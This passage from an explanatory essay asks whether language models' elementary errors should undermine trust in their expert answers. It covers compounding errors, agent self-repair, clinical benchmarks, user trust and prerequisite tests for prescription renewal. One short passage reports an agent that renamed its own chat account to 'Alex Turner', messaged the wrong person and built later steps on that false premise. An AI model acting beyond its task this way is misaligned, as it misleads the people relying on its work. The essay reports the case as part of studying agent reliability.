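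To check that these internal values affect the answer, the researchers copied them from one question to another. In a simpler task with one fact and 100 dots, DeepSeek V3 gave the first question's answer to the second question 13% of the time. Copying the values also made that answer much more likely in general.

A model may therefore have worked through intermediate steps even if it wrote none down. But Brauer and colleagues chose short problems with clear intermediate values, and it would be much harder to know what to look for inside a model working on a research-level proof.

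### Have researchers tested current models?

In one of the best-known criticisms of AI reasoning, Apple researchers reported in 2025 that reasoning models suffered a "complete accuracy collapse" under surprisingly simple conditions. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that these results were wrong. He attributed them to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. The article doesn't mention any test that confirms this, and Bubeck said it would be interesting to revisit the results.

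His reply was about Apple's work, but the same question applies to the other experiments. Only two of the findings in the table come from models released in 2026.

| Finding | Newest models tested | Any from 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that the steps contradict | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No |
| Questions learned by rote | Qwen3-32B | No |
| Better diagnosis from cases than from textbooks | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | No |
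| Poor predictions of force | o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No |
| No harm from training on irrelevant working | Small models made for the experiment | No |
| Steps with little effect on the answer | Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.6-35B, Nemotron3-Super-120B | Yes |
| Better answers with filler tokens | Kimi K2.5 | Yes |
| Facts retrieved but not combined | DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 | No |

None of these is among the strongest commercial models of late 2026, and outsiders can't run some of the tests on those models. To measure the effect of each step, researchers need the original chain of thought, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish. When Bubeck said that OpenAI had released the chain of thought behind a famous proof, he was referring to a summary that two people had rewritten with the help of another model.

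Anyone with an account could repeat this experiment on GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 by asking a question directly and then asking about its intermediate facts.

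## Trust in long chains of reasoning

If someone asks the model about the intermediate facts and finds that it gets some of them wrong, they may well stop trusting the longer answer too. They would argue that the answer is unreliable because it depends on basic steps at which the model is unreliable.

But the answer may not depend on those steps. A model's miscounting of vials is no reason to doubt the pump rate it gives. Even when the usual method includes a step, the model may have used a different one, and many steps in a written chain of thought have little effect on the answer.

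The model's reliability at those steps in actual use also matters. A quiz taken at high reasoning effort is weak evidence of how the model will do in long calculations run at low effort, where even GPT-6.2 Astra is much less reliable at elementary mathematics.

If an answer relies on steps that the model sometimes gets wrong, how likely the answer is to be wrong depends on the number of steps, whether the errors occur together and whether anything corrects them.

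### Twenty steps at 97%

If each step is right with probability p, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the answer, then a chain of n steps gives the right answer with probability pⁿ. This is the same formula as pass^k, applied to different steps instead of repeated attempts. For twenty steps at 97% each, the probability is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around to find the number of steps H at which the chance of a perfect run falls to s:

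H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 97% accuracy per step, the chance of completing a chain without an error drops below one half at 23 steps. At 99% it takes 69 steps, and at 99.9% it takes 693. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny on a quiz, but it lets a model complete a chain about ten times as long with the same chance of making no errors.

Errors that share a cause occur together. Suppose a model calculates the rates for twenty pumps, and recalls the number of micrograms in a milligram only once, at the start. If it gets that fact right 97% of the time and nothing else fails, all twenty rates are right 97% of the time and all twenty are wrong the other 3%.

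Both cases average 0.6 wrong rates per batch. But independent errors affect 46% of batches, usually at only one pump, so a nurse who checks a single pump will probably miss them. The shared error affects every pump, so checking any one reveals it, provided the nurse doesn't take the conversion factor from the model.

Correction can also change the result considerably.

| How the twenty steps work | Chance that all are right |
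|---|---|
| Independent, each right 97% of the time | 54% |
| The same, but the model repairs half its errors in time | 74% |
| The same, but with a majority vote of three attempts at every step | 95% |
| All depend on one fact, which is right 97% of the time | 97% |

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) cites an experiment that kept a task going for a million steps by dividing it into small parts, checking each part for errors and taking votes. Voting works on independent errors because two attempts out of three rarely fail together, but it can't fix a fact that the model gets wrong every time.

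An outside check can also help at the end of the chain. If a checker recognises every wrong answer and the model can start again, the chain with a 54% chance of success will produce a right answer within three attempts about 90% of the time. With a checker that misses one wrong answer in ten, about 8% of the accepted answers will be wrong.

### Adding up a long list

To measure errors over a long task, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. It didn't need to plan anything or remember any facts from training, because the prompt contained the list and the instructions.

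All but the smallest models in the first experiment were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had been constant, it would have been at most about 95% per turn, lower than on the first turn, so its accuracy must have fallen along the way.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. The more wrong answers they inserted, the more mistakes the models made at turn 100. Larger models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 stayed nearly perfect when all their earlier answers were right, but they too got worse after wrong ones. Each mistake makes the next more likely, an effect Sinha and colleagues call "self-conditioning", so a score on single questions overestimates how well these models will do in a long chain.

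Reasoning seems to remove the effect of earlier mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did equally well at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were right or wrong. This may be because they didn't refer back to those answers in their reasoning. Models that weren't trained to reason this way still showed some of the effect when asked to check their own work.

The researchers also looked for the longest sum that leading models could do in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. The last column of the table shows the error rate per step, calculated from that length with the formula above.

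| Model | Longest sum | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 steps | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 steps | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 steps | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 steps | 1 in 540 |

At GPT-5's rate, twenty steps would all be right 99.8% of the time, so 97% is far too pessimistic for this kind of step, even for a model from 2025. These rates include any mistakes that the models noticed and fixed while reasoning. But looking up a number and adding it is about as simple as a step can be, so the result is weak evidence about steps such as deciding why a patient takes two strengths of the same tablet.

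### Do models repair their own mistakes?

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,259 recorded runs in which AI agents used websites and desktop programs. Two AI models and three researchers identified 1,403 errors, and the agents fixed 725 of them (52%) without help. They usually did so within two or three steps, but one repair took 78 steps.

On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 46% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 66%. Small models may do much worse. *ReflectPO* (2026), a paper on training agents to recover from errors, reports that Qwen3-8B repaired only about 19% of its wrong steps. That paper used different tasks and an AI judge, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

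Repairing only some errors may not be enough. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they repaired every error, 18% when they repaired some and 21% when they repaired none. Part of this difference probably comes from the tasks, since hard tasks are more likely both to produce errors that agents can't fix and to fail for other reasons. The 21% also shows that an unrepaired error doesn't always ruin the result, contrary to the assumption behind the formula pⁿ.

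Wang and colleagues use a simple model, with illustrative rather than measured probabilities, to show how much repairing errors could matter in a long run. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of acquiring one, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. If the agent never repairs errors, only about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of repairing an error at each step, it fixes five out of six errors before they become fatal, and about 60% of runs survive.

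They did examine 95 real runs that failed, using Claude to read and label each one. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, which may be why these results look worse than those of Duan and colleagues. It would exclude any run in which an agent noticed a contradiction, fixed the error and finished the job. The study therefore shows that agents can overlook good evidence, but not how often they do.

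Wang and colleagues describe a real example of the shared-fact case. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It changed the name on its own chat account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Every later step relied on the false assumption that it had asked the right person. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes the same pattern in data analysis, where an early mistake such as a missing filter can lead to results that are "internally consistent yet fundamentally wrong".

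Agents that use a computer also get feedback that a model working through a problem in text does not. An agent that clicks the wrong button sees the wrong page, but a model that leaves out a conversion factor gets no sign of the error and can carry the wrong number into the next step. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, agents flagged a faulty tool in 91% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error message, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value.

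*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that when models correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, their answers don't reliably improve and can get worse. It also discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder for them to find. If that is right, self-correction will become less useful as models improve, although there will also be fewer errors to correct.

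### Whole clinical cases

A correct diagnosis does little for a patient if the doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* (Cha, Zhao and Zong, 2026) therefore scored models on complete cases as well as single questions. It used 189 cases from China's medical licensing exams of 2017 to 2021. Each case has a description of a patient and two to four questions, for example about the diagnosis and then the treatment. A case counted as solved only if the model answered every question correctly.

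| Model | Questions right | Whole cases right | Cases expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.9% | 79.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.6% | 76.2% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.8% | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The second column is more useful for a hospital, because a model that gets a dependable-sounding 90% of questions right still makes a mistake in at least one case out of five.

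The last column suggests that the models score lower on complete cases than on single questions because each case asks several questions instead of one. The models solved about as many cases as they would if their errors were scattered at random, and three of the four did slightly better than that. This explanation is simpler than Cha and colleagues' conclusion that models have trouble with complete cases that doesn't show up in their single-question scores.

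The same applies to the finding that larger models have a smaller gap. In the Qwen2.5 family, the gap fell from 26.3 percentage points for the smallest model to 13.5 for the largest. For a case with two questions, the expected gap is p − p², where p is the model's accuracy. That is 19 points at the smallest model's accuracy of 74.4% and 9 points at the largest model's 89.6%, so the gap would roughly halve even if larger models were no better at handling whole cases.

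The study also couldn't test how errors spread, because the researchers asked every question in a separate conversation. A physician judged that later questions built on earlier ones in 156 of the 189 cases, but a model that got the diagnosis wrong didn't see that answer when choosing the treatment. In a single conversation, it might have repeated the mistake, or the treatment question might have led it to reconsider. Asking the same questions both ways would show which happens more often.

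### Judging by results

A hospital can measure the reliability of a model's dose calculations by having pharmacists check several hundred finished ones and count the errors, instead of multiplying the reliabilities of the individual steps. The count already reflects mistakes that share a cause, mistakes that happen not to affect the answer, and mistakes that the model later corrects. If a model fails a quiz on units but gets a thousand varied pump rates right, then the argument that weak basic knowledge makes its final answers unreliable is wrong, at least for pump rates. The model may convert units reliably when it calculates a dose and make mistakes only on the quiz.

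A model's track record has to be long to show that its error rate is low. A model that gets 3% of its calculations wrong has about a 5% chance of getting 100 in a row right, so a perfect record on 100 calculations is decent evidence that the error rate is below 3%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes a perfect record on about 3,000. A track record also applies only to the model version and setting that were tested. Claude Opus 5 rejected most of the impossible engineering problems in three runs and fewer than half in the fourth.

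Some outputs can be trusted even without a track record. Lean is a computer program that checks every inference in a formal mathematical proof. If a proof passes, the theorem is true, even if the model that wrote it fails at simple tasks like counting. Someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but this is usually far less work than checking the proof.

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein shapes, also works even though nobody knows exactly how. Bubeck took a similar view of reasoning models, saying it is more productive to discuss what they can do than to discount their abilities because of how they work.

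This reply is convincing for proofs and any other work that can be checked easily and independently of the model. It is weaker for a medication review. No program can confirm that a frail patient is better off without a statin, so a clinician has to go through the record, which uses up much of the time the model was supposed to save.

### What a track record leaves out

Mitchell also thinks that researchers should want "the right answer for the right reason", and not only in fields where they can verify results. The reason matters because it affects whether the model's next answer will be right. The model that multiplies by 0.0375 to get a pump rate is always right until the hospital buys bags of a different strength. No number of correct answers for the old bags would reveal the problem, but asking the model how the rate depends on the bag might.

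*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) offers a general account of this difference. People depend on pilots, doctors and mechanics to cope with situations that nobody has seen them handle. The paper calls this ability "robust competence" and argues that it is hard to observe directly. A track record takes effort to compile, covers a small and mostly routine sample of cases, and can look the same for two people who would respond very differently to a new case. People therefore look for understanding as a sign of robust competence. A novice driver may know to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red, but a mechanic who understands how the coolant circulates can also work out that a faulty thermostat might be the cause.

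On this account, to understand a subject is to have a mental model of how its parts are related. Such a model makes the subject more predictable, and whatever is predictable takes less space to describe. If L stands for the length of a description, M for the model and D for the data, then M compresses the data when:

L(M) + L(D | M) < L(D)

Kepler's three laws, plus a few numbers for each planet, replace a thick book of observed positions. But a learner can only fit a model to past data, and the fit may rely on a coincidence that won't continue. Such a coincidence shortens the description of past data, which is all a track record covers, without helping to predict future data.

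The networks trained on the 15 puzzle and on planetary orbits were each almost perfect at the task they had learned but failed at a closely related one. More testing on the original tasks would not have revealed these failures.

It is less clear how to tell whether a language model understands something. Queloz and Beckmann list several signs of understanding, including concise explanations, success on hard cases, good answers to "what if" questions, and errors that follow a pattern. They say these signs work because showing them all consistently without the right mental model is difficult, "at least for human agents".

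Two of the signs already look doubtful for AI. In the potemkin test, models defined concepts almost perfectly and then misused them, so a good explanation is weak evidence that a model can use a concept correctly. Patterned errors aren't very reassuring either. The models that counted fused kidneys as two were consistent and drew on real knowledge of normal anatomy, but their answer would still mislead a surgeon.

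Explanation could also fail as a test of understanding because an AI system might understand a subject that it can't explain. Queloz and Beckmann expect AI systems to have "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated to put into words. Human experts look for simple principles because they have to convince and teach others, but a system trained only to predict accurately doesn't have to do either.

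That leaves hard cases and altered ones, such as a pump with a new kind of bag. But success on these is also a track record, on less familiar tasks, so both sides can agree on much of the testing. They still disagree about whether any set of tests can cover the cases that nobody has thought of. A basic-knowledge failure is most informative about those cases. A hospital that has checked 3,000 ordinary pump rates has little reason to care that the model failed a question about micrograms. But if the hospital wants to use the model for a drug it has never tested, the failure is a good reason to check the first results by hand.

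### What people infer from an expert answer

Most users guess what a model can do from a few answers, without a long record of its performance or a careful test. In the 2023 experiment with management consultants, those who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities did worse than those who worked without it. This result shows that trusting a model on the wrong task can lead to worse work, but it doesn't show what the consultants had inferred from the model's earlier answers.

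*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measures how people use a model's answer to one question to judge whether it will answer another correctly. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks.

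For most random pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's minds about whether it could answer the other. When it did, they could be badly wrong. Some saw Llama-2-70B answer an economics question correctly and became more confident that it could do a sum with several negative numbers, which it got wrong. The sum is basic because schools teach it earlier, but the economics question needed only simple arithmetic, so the failure doesn't cast much doubt on the economics answer.

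The paper also explains how a better model can give worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn in between. A user quickly sees the first model's limits and gives it only arithmetic, which it always gets right. After seeing the second model solve an advanced problem, the user gives it all three kinds of question. If these are equally common, a third of its answers will be wrong.

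Vafa and colleagues report that something like this happened with GPT-4. They scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, b is the person's confidence that the answer would be right, and α is the weight given to wrong answers. A high α represents a user who relies on the model only when nearly certain that it is right. Of eight models, GPT-4 scored best for users who needed 50% confidence to rely on a model and worst for users who needed 99%.

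The second of these results is less certain than the first. At 99%, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model, the much smaller Alpaca, scored 0.392. The score at that level depends almost entirely on wrong answers, so people were a little over 60% confident in the wrong answers of either model. The estimate comes from only 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the difference of 0.013 could easily be chance. It also relies on a language model's predictions of what people would believe.

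In Nature in the same year, Zhou and colleagues reported a related problem: larger models still made mistakes on questions people find easy, so users couldn't safely trust them at any level of difficulty. All of this research used models that are now obsolete, but its findings about people may have held up better. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expect an AI system's abilities to be correlated, and still expect this after seeing evidence against it. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarises an experiment in which people assumed that what is hard for humans is also hard for a language model.

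In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked on grammar, travel planning and questions about images with a simulated AI system whose accuracy differed for each task. People who finished one task with 10 points more confidence in the system began the next with 3 to 4 points more. As participants saw results, they adjusted their confidence in the right direction, but only about half as fast as they would have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

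Biswas and colleagues say that a rational user would judge the system afresh on each task. That seems too strict, because the same system did all three tasks, and a system that is good at one thing is often better than average at others. The slow learning is more worrying. A user who starts out too confident in the model, perhaps because it has just solved a hard problem, may need to see many elementary mistakes before losing that confidence.

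In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether mistakes on easy tasks damage trust more than mistakes on hard ones. Each of the 577 participants watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams and saw it fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and win 50 cents whenever it succeeded.

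Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, and those who had seen it fail on complex ones bid 25, but this difference could be due to chance. Failures on the simple diagrams lowered people's stated expectations of AI slightly more than failures on the complex ones.

Anthis and colleagues conclude that people didn't mind the jagged pattern in this setting, but some participants may instead have learned it. Someone who has seen a tool fail only on simple diagrams might sensibly bid less for those and more for complex ones, which would leave the average unchanged. The diagrams were also a mild test of the worry about basic knowledge, because an error in a three-box flow chart put no one's safety at risk.

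### Can models tell what is hard?

It would help if a model could warn users which steps were likely to go wrong. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well more than 20 models could estimate how hard exam questions would be for students. The questions came from American medical licensing exams, Cambridge English tests and the SAT, and the researchers knew how real students had done on them.

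The models were poor judges of how difficult questions were for students. According to The Decoder's *The "curse of knowledge"*, the rank correlation between their estimates and the real difficulty averaged less than 0.50, where 1 would be perfect agreement. GPT-5 scored 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44. On the medical exam, most models easily answered the questions that students failed most often. Telling a model to act like a weak student usually changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

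Li and colleagues also checked whether models were more likely to get a question wrong if they had rated it as difficult for students. The ratings predicted the models' own mistakes barely better than chance. The Decoder describes this as a lack of self-awareness, but even a model that knew exactly which questions students find hard would fail this test if it made its mistakes on different questions, as models often do. A fairer test of whether a model can flag its own weak steps would be to ask it how likely it is to get each step right, then compare its estimates with its results over many attempts.

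## Whether a test of basic knowledge should come before high-stakes use

Since neither users nor models are good at predicting which steps will go wrong, a hospital may want to test a model's basic knowledge before using it in patient care. A prerequisite gate requires the model to pass such a test before anyone gives it the task. For example, a model that will renew prescriptions might first have to show that it can convert units and recognise drug names.

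### Why test the basics first?

Many professions already test basic knowledge before allowing people to do high-stakes work. American medical students usually take a licensing exam on the science behind medicine before they take one on patient care. Japan's medical licensing exam includes a set of essential questions on which candidates must score at least 80%, so a high score on the rest of the exam can't make up for poor basic knowledge.

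A separate test of the basics may be even more useful for models than for people, because a model's expert scores are a poorer guide to its basic knowledge than a person's are. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, solved more of the valid engineering problems than GPT-5.5 did but rejected far fewer of the impossible ones, which contained contradictory data. A buyer who saw only the scores on the valid problems would have picked Claude Opus 4.8.

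Basic tests are also quick to score, because most of the questions have a fixed answer that a program can check, while judging a whole clinical case takes an expert. Agha, Jalil and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimate that scoring one response in detail takes 15 to 20 minutes, so 300 responses would take 75 to 100 hours. Regulators may not have that much time for every system. Utah officials have asked the state's medical board for help with about 40 proposals for new pilots, according to *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide deck for the board. A basic test could rule out the weakest systems before doctors spend any time on them.

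### What if expert answers don't depend on the basics?

Requiring a model to pass a test of basic knowledge is useful only if the results predict how well it will do the task, and they may not. A model that sets infusion pumps by multiplying by 0.0375 could fail every question about micrograms and still get every rate right, as long as the hospital keeps using bags of the same concentration. The requirement would then exclude a useful system.

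A model could also pass a test of basic knowledge and still fail at the task. The models in the potemkin test defined nearly every concept correctly but then misused many of them. Maloo (2026) similarly reports in *KWBench* that models given business problems could explain the relevant idea from game theory but didn't apply it unless someone pointed it out.

To settle this, researchers would have to find out whether basic scores still predict errors on real work after they take expert scores into account. Comparing basic scores with error rates isn't enough, because newer models tend to do better at everything. Researchers could instead fit a formula like this one to the results of many models:

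ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × (expert score) + c × (basic score)

Here p is the chance of an error on the real task, and a, b and c are numbers chosen to fit the data. If c is clearly negative, among models with the same expert score, those that do better on basic knowledge make fewer errors. If c is close to zero, the gate adds almost nothing to the expert benchmark's prediction of errors.

There are few leading models, and those from the same company probably resemble each other, so it may be easier to look for a pattern within a single model. Utah, for example, lets an AI system handle prescription renewals for about 190 drugs. Researchers could quiz the system about each drug and then check whether its errors in real renewals involve the drugs it got wrong on the quiz.

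Suppose those drugs make up a tenth of renewals, and the system makes errors in 5% of those renewals and 1% of the rest. Those drugs would account for 36% of all errors, and leaving them to doctors would cut the system's error rate from 1.4% to 1%. If the error rate were 1.4% in both groups, the quiz would not help identify which drugs to leave to doctors.

Some older results in mathematics suggest that a model that fails an easy question is more likely to fail a harder one, though the link is not always strong. The ConsisEval scores imply that when GPT-4 Turbo failed an easy maths question, its chance of solving the harder version was only about a sixth lower than usual. The link was stronger for GPT-4o on We-Math. On the problems it solved, it also got the component parts right clearly more often than it would have if its errors were random. Harder questions depend on easier ones unusually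 clearly in school mathematics, so the link could well be weaker for prescriptions.

Agha and colleagues plan to publish scores for six leading models on 13 aspects of clinical reasoning in winter 2027, based on 3,600 answers to 100 cases. These data could show whether models that gather information poorly also tend to choose bad treatments. But each answer receives all 13 scores, so a single misunderstanding could lower several of them at once. A separate test of the basics would avoid this problem.

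The objection is convincing against a general test of elementary skills, such as counting coffee mugs. It is weaker when every safe method depends on the same fact. Sildenafil, a drug for erectile dysfunction, can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure in people who take nitrates for angina. Any safe method of renewing a sildenafil prescription therefore has to detect whether the patient takes a nitrate. A model might do this by memorising a list of dangerous pairs instead of learning what each drug contains, which is fine if the list is complete. The test should therefore check whether the model makes the right decision, as well as whether it can recite the fact.

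### A gate for renewing prescriptions

Errors that models have made at similar tasks are a good starting point for a test of basic knowledge. In the NHS study, the model mistook Monomil XL, a brand of nitrate, for an opioid. A system that made this mistake could approve sildenafil for a patient who must not take it. But even by the broadest count, missing knowledge explains only 68 of the 178 failures in the study, so a perfect test of facts would leave most of them undetected.

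The next step is to list what the job involves. Doctronic, which runs Utah's first pilot, has to make eight checks before each renewal, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025. Its AI has to confirm the exact drug and dose, the condition being treated and whether the drug is working, and ask about side effects, other medicines, recent changes in health, allergies and symptoms.

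A tester can turn the knowledge behind each check into a pair of small cases, one safe and one unsafe. All the drugs being renewed in these examples are on Utah's list.

| Knowledge | Safe to renew | Needs a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| What a branded drug contains | Sildenafil, for a patient who also takes a brand of hay fever tablet | Sildenafil, for a patient who also takes a brand of nitrate |
| How doses combine | Two strengths of ramipril that add up to the intended dose | Two strengths of ramipril, one of which was meant to replace the other |
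| Which drugs are closely related | Ramipril, for a patient who got a rash from penicillin | Ramipril, for a patient whose face swelled up on lisinopril |
| What a lab result means | Spironolactone, with a potassium level of 4.2 mmol/L | Spironolactone, with a potassium level of 6.2 mmol/L |
| Which illnesses rule a drug out | Propranolol, for a patient with newly diagnosed migraine | Propranolol, for a patient with newly diagnosed asthma |

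The pairs are necessary because a system that sent every request to a doctor would get all the dangerous cases right, just as a model that always recommends driving would pass the car wash test.

Testers then need many variants of each case, with different ages, doses, brand names and wording. If a model fails a random variant with probability p, it gets n of them right in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, this probability must be no more than 5%:

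(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Showing that the failure rate is below 1% therefore takes 299 trials without an error. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995.

Asking the same question again may not count as a new trial. Suppose testers ask 60 questions five times each and the model gets all 300 answers right. If its errors are gaps that appear every time, the repeats add no information, and the test shows only that the failure rate is below about 5%. A better test would use 299 different variants and repeat some of them to see whether any errors are occasional slips.

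The last step is to decide how many errors to allow. Allowing none would reject many models that are good enough. Every row in the next table gives the same 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

| Errors allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing with a true failure rate of 0.1% | Chance of passing with a true failure rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
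| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |

The problem gets worse as more skills are tested. If a model has a 0.1% failure rate on each of eight separate tests and no errors are allowed, it will pass all eight only about 9% of the time. If each test instead allows two errors in 628 trials, it will pass them all 81% of the time. The extra trials add little work if a program does the grading.

The two columns of cases also need different limits on the failure rate. Renewing sildenafil for someone on nitrates could kill them, while sending a safe request to a doctor mostly wastes the doctor's time. A hospital might require a failure rate below 0.1% for the first kind of error and accept 10% for the second.

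### Practical objections

Companies will train their models on any test that matters. This is harmless if the model learns which drugs are nitrates, but it may learn only the test answers. A small Llama model trained on the puzzle about Alice's brother solved that puzzle and still failed a very similar one. Testers can reduce the problem by keeping the questions secret and writing new variants for each attempt. They should also limit attempts, because a model with a 1% failure rate has only a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test on a single attempt, but about a 51% chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

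An update to the model can make a test result worthless. An unannounced update may explain why Claude Opus 5 did so much worse in its fourth run on the impossible engineering problems. A replacement model with a good overall score may also fail cases that the old model handled. The top two models on *KWBench* both passed only 31.7% of the tasks that at least one of them passed. The gate can be repeated whenever the model, the prompt or the settings change. This favours having a gate, because repeating an automatic test is much easier than asking doctors to review another few hundred patients.

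A model may not need to store a fact that it can look up. It can find what Monomil XL contains in a drug database, so failing to recall the answer is not a good reason to reject the whole system. The test should cover the whole system, including its tools. Doctronic's AI, for example, checks each prescription with Surescripts, a network that pharmacies and doctors use to share prescription records. Some trials should make the tool fail or return an outdated dose, because agents often accept plausible but wrong values.

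Rejecting a useful system can also harm patients. Doctronic notes in its proposal, which is part of the agreement, that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. Someone there who can't get a renewal may stop taking their blood pressure tablets. People make elementary mistakes too, so a sensible threshold depends on how often doctors and pharmacists would get the same cases wrong.

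A system that fails the test can still be approved for some drugs. If it makes errors only with blood thinners, the hospital can leave those to doctors and let the system renew hay fever tablets. Utah has already removed one drug from the pilot's list, and Doctronic left out all injectable drugs from the start.

### Other ways to catch the same errors

A gate is one of several safeguards, and each misses different errors.

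| Safeguard | When it applies | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test of prerequisites | Before use | Poor judgement by a model that knows the facts |
| Test on the task itself | Before use | Rare cases that don't come up in the test |
| Check on each output | During use | Errors that the checker can't recognise |
| Abstention | During use | Errors that the model is confident about |

Testing the model on the task itself is the most direct method. Nobody has to guess which knowledge the model relies on, and the test can detect errors of judgement that a basic-knowledge test would miss. A hospital that could run only one test should test the task. The main advantage of a basic-knowledge test before use is that it can focus on dangerous cases that rarely occur in ordinary work.

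Checks on each output can catch an error even if the model has changed since the last test. A database of drug interactions can block every renewal that combines sildenafil with a nitrate, but only if the system has recorded the nitrate, so it won't help if the AI didn't ask about other medicines. In Utah, pharmacists also see that a renewal came from an AI system, and they can send it to a doctor.

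When a model abstains, it passes the case to a person instead of deciding. This lowers the model's error rate only if it abstains more often on cases it would have got wrong. A model that gets 3% of renewals wrong and sends a random quarter of them to a doctor will still get 3% of the rest wrong. If a model classifies Monomil XL as an opioid with high confidence, nothing prompts it to abstain.

Another option is to change how testers score tasks. *KWBench* has 223 tasks, most of them based on real incidents at work, and each has some core criteria. An answer that fails any core criterion gets zero, however good the rest is. In one task, a company receives an acquisition offer with a 48-hour deadline. An answer that carefully calculates what the company is worth still fails if it misses that the short deadline suggests the buyer thinks the price is low.

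Of the 16 models that Maloo tested, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, passing the core criteria on 27.9% of tasks. Answers that passed met about 83% of the other criteria on average. Answers that scored zero still met roughly half, so a reader could easily have mistaken them for competent work. Every model could run code, so arithmetic probably doesn't explain the failures.

The models could have met most of the core criteria and still had a low pass rate. If a task had five core criteria and a model met each one 80% of the time independently, it would meet all five, and so pass, only 33% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 is also older than the strongest models of late 2026.

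All-or-nothing scoring suits prescription renewals well. If each check counted equally, a system that made seven of the eight checks perfectly but overlooked the nitrate would score 88%, even though that mistake could kill the patient. Japan's medical exam similarly fails candidates who pick too many options that would seriously harm a patient. But testers have to decide in advance which criteria are essential, and if they include too many, good systems will score zero for minor faults.

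### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the broadest rules on accuracy. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate enough for their purpose, and their makers must state in the instructions the level of accuracy and how they measured it. The accuracy required depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, according to the European Commission's *Recital 74*. Systems must also perform consistently for as long as they are in use, which is close to the idea of a reliability floor. But Article 15 doesn't require a separate test of prerequisites, so a developer could comply by reporting a good score on the task itself.

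These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. A system that renews prescriptions would probably belong in the second group, because European law generally treats software that makes treatment decisions as a medical device. The European Union amended the Act in 2026 but did not change the wording of Article 15.

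Technical standards could still introduce a test of basic knowledge. The law presumes that a system following the EU's official standards meets the matching requirements. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on how companies manage quality. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for measuring accuracy, which could cover prerequisite knowledge too (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*).

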